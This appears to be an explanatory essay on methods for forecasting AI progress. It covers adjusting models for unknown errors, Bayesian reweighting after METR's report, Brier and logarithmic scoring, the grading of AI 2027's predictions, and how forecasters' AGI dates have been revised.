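Combining more forecasts doesn't always improve the estimate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of AI forecasting programs with ten professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the humans, and a team of all 274 scored 12.08 below. A forecaster should likewise give a poor model little or no weight.

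### Room for errors that no model contains

Varying a model's inputs can't reveal what its equations leave out. In 2026, the AI Futures Project found such an omission in its own model, which didn't include the time developers need to retrain their AI after finding a better algorithm. As a result, the model overestimated the speed of the later stages of progress.

In the project's August 2026 update, each forecaster allowed for such errors by starting from the average of the three methods for Automated Coder and then adjusting it by judgement. Brendan Halstead thought his model's probabilities for its arrival, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were too confident, so he cut them to 60% and 80%. Allowing a one in eight chance that some obstacle keeps Automated Coder from arriving before 2035 would have almost the same effect, lowering 70% and 90% to 61% and 79%.

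Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. He had done the same with the project's 2025 model, choosing 2030 when it gave December 2028 for a slightly more demanding milestone, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the new model was better tested. Less than three months later, he moved his forecast much earlier because of METR's report.

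Unknown errors can make a model too slow as well as too fast, so the allowance for them should widen the distribution at both ends. One way is to add a broad distribution to the mixture. Suppose the model gives 5% by the end of 2027, 70% by January 2030 and 90% by January 2035, and the broad alternative gives 20%, 50% and 65%. With a 20% weight on the alternative, the results are 8%, 66% and 85%. (Apart from the 70% and 90%, these figures are invented.)

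Halstead did something similar for the time between Automated Coder and TED-AI. He capped this gap in many of his simulated runs because the model left out AI's effect on making chips. With 25% probability, he also set a minimum gap of six months, in case some research steps can't be sped up.

### When agreement is evidence

Kokotajlo said his three dates for Automated Coder agreed independently, because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied. But the methods could share an error, since someone who expects fast progress may choose a high current uplift, a low revenue requirement and a short required time horizon even without calculating the dates. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, although Lifland saw the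 output of a simplified uplift model before setting his. All three methods also use the same assumptions about growth in computing power and staff.

Suppose each of the three methods has a typical error of two years. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a typical error of 1.2 years. If the errors of each pair of methods have a correlation of 0.8, the average's typical error is 1.9 years, hardly better than using one method. A fairer test would have a different person set the inputs for each method without seeing the others' results.

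The November update has the same weakness. Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations to forecast when AI could replace a company's research staff, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so a single mistake about what is happening there could shift nearly all the dates in the same direction.

### Updating a model on a surprising measurement

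In the same update, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up they had inferred from METR's report. This applies the reweighting rule by treating each run as a separate model and giving the runs that don't match a weight of zero. The median date for replacing the research staff became February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median date moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

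Even their most aggressive model had given a 1.7-fold speed-up less than a 4% chance. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting what it did if the speed-up was real, and a 10% chance if it wasn't (both figures are invented). The probability that the speed-up is real would then rise from 4% to only 25%, whereas someone who started at 30% would now be at 77%.

Anyone who thinks the speed-up is probably real must therefore either trust the measurement much more than this or accept that 4% was too low before the report appeared. If 4% was too low, that would suggest a fault in the model, which would also affect the runs that passed the filter. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. The measurement is also imprecise. They note that METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

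### Scoring forecasts

Two formulas are in common use for scoring a forecast once people know the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so scores closer to zero are better. For the example of a breakthrough by the end of 2028:

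| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 | −1.05 | −0.43 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |

Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 35% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.23 by reporting 35%, and a worse score of 0.29 by reporting 60%. The scores differ most on extreme errors. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but someone who gives an event no chance gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity if it happens. The logarithmic score also matches the reweighting rule. If nothing happens by the end of 2028, the slow model's logarithmic score is 0.81 higher, and exp(0.81) is 2.25, the ratio of the new weights (69% to 31%).

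A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because an event given a 10% chance should sometimes happen. Even twenty events are too few. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty independent events a 70% chance, about 14 will happen on average, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable. If the true chance of each event were only 55%, the total would still fall in that range about three times out of four. Judging forecasts about AI takes even more events, because one boom or slump affects many of them at once.

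Small differences in score are equally hard to interpret. In Wilson's tournament, the 0.26-point gap between the humans and the best programs had a p-value of 0.935, so if the two groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

AGI will arrive at most once, and by then it will be too late to use the score of a forecast about it. Forecasters can get earlier feedback by also predicting intermediate results, such as revenue or test scores, and scoring all of those predictions, including the ones that fail. Redwood Research regretted that Anthropic had published no such predictions alongside its forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027.

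### How AI 2027 has done

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, did include predictions of this kind. It described AI automating coding early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. In February 2026 its authors compared the predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and gave each numerical measure a pace. A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. These examples come from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

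| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% at the start | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they put the pace at about 65%, though the figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the fifteen individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred averaging by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. The pace for time horizons was 66% against the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error, or 104% against the corrected curve, which was less steep.

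One critic pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data-centre construction, and that uplift, which is closer to the scenario's main claim, was at only 17% of its predicted level. Part of this gap arose because the authors had lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point. Revenue, however, later moved further ahead of the prediction.

In a July note added to the grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised their figure for the pace to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%. That update also listed predictions that had missed, including that China would merge its AI projects under government direction by mid-2026 and that AI would become more prominent in opinion surveys than it did.

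The scenario allowed 1.75 years from publication to automated coding. At 75% of that pace, it would take 2.33 years, which would put automated coding in the middle of 2027. A pace of 90% gives March 2027, and a pace of 60% gives early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his August forecast for Automated Coder one month earlier to take this into account.

The calculation assumes that one pace applies to everything that follows, which is doubtful. In February the authors expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence. At a pace of 65%, that stretch would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, but with slower growth it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up implied by METR's report was five months ahead of the scenario. That measure had previously been far behind, and some of the change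 must come from better measurement rather than faster progress. The predictions graded so far cover an uneventful part of the scenario, so they provide little evidence about how quickly superintelligence would follow.

### Two forecasters' revisions since 2021

Kokotajlo and Lifland have a longer public record than most AI forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI:

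| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project. The November update brought their forecasts forward again.

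The definition of AGI varied over the years. In November 2023, for example, Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. News reports added to the confusion by comparing the title of *AI 2027* with his later median and concluding that he had delayed his prediction by several years. According to the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started writing but had moved later by publication. The whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, and they kept it partly because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

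Revising a forecast frequently is not in itself a fault. A forecaster who uses evidence well can't predict the direction of the next revision, because any predictable change should already be in the forecast. Someone who responds to evidence might therefore reverse direction, as Kokotajlo did when he moved from 2027 to 2030 and then back towards earlier dates. A forecast can also move without new evidence. With a constant hazard rate, the median moves one year later for every year that passes without the event. Kokotajlo's median moved more than three years later between January 2025 and January 2026, so most of that shift requires another explanation.

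Lifland's revisions up to April 2025 look more like a slow response. His median went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031, getting earlier each time. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way only one time in sixteen. In 2021 he was deliberately discounting the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who expected AGI soon. In 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two tests. His shift from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, however, partly reflected corrections to the project's model after a critic found mistakes in it, so it is better evidence about the model's quality than about AI.

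Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the revisions of November 2026. He thinks many of them corrected an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace of work. He put the chance of AI taking over a company's research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli worries about the opposite error and calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He counts Google DeepMind's recent catch-up in public models as evidence that help from AI isn't yet decisive, because its research automation looked less advanced than Anthropic's.

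A numerical test can detect overreaction. If a forecaster starts with probability p for a fixed event, the squared changes in that probability should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p). A forecast that goes from 50% to 20%, back to 50%, down to 20% and up to 50% has a total of 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, above the limit of 0.25. One sequence can exceed the limit by chance, but a forecaster who usually exceeds it is reacting too strongly. The test requires repeated probabilities for the same date, so it can't be run on a list of medians alone.

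Uncertainty should also shrink on average as evidence arrives, though it can sometimes grow. The AI Futures Project expects to become slightly more confident if its forecast dates stay the same or move earlier. If they move later, it may become less confident, because computing power and staff will be growing more slowly by then and the remaining probability will be spread over more years.

### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

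The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the superforecasters' inputs to Cotra's model, also asked directly about AI. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 1% | 3% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
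| Date of "advanced AI" (90% interval) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) |
| AGI by 2070, asked after the tournament | 13% | 25% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions from many fields of expertise, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a particular Atari game. Nobody could score such distant questions at the time, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. That encourages careful thought, but it can't correct an error the whole group shares.

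Some answers were inconsistent. For example, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of economic growth above 15% in one year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. The experts gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. A later deadline can't make an event less likely, so probabilities this small probably depend heavily on how the question is worded.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked forecasts on several shorter-range AI questions in 2025. In July of that year, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%, for logarithmic scores of about −3.8 and −2.5. Both groups also underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI models, and the superforecasters were again further off. The four results all reflect the same rapid progress, so together they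 provide much less evidence than four independent tests would.

Forecasts for 2025 were too high in some cases and too low in others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which respondents predicted a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 81%. They also predicted only about half of the combined revenue that the leading companies actually earned.

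Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and a good rule would have been to expect anything they predicted within six months to take six to eighteen. This result covers one period of fast progress, in which anyone who always predicts rapid change would have scored well. It gives some reason to put more weight on insiders' short-range predictions, but very little reason to trust their dates for AGI.

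Surveys can also show what evidence would settle a disagreement. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When told to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the groups gave medians of 20.5% and 18%. Most of their disagreement about compute growth was therefore about whether AI would reach that level. They still disagreed widely about later effects, such as a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. With so few participants, these medians could easily change in a larger survey.

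AI programs may soon make such comparisons much cheaper. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, while a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Researchers don't yet know how well the programs do on less ordinary questions, including conditional ones like METR's. A forecaster can already use them to estimate the probabilities of dozens of intermediate results due within a few months, then score those estimates before relying on the same programs to forecast a date years away.
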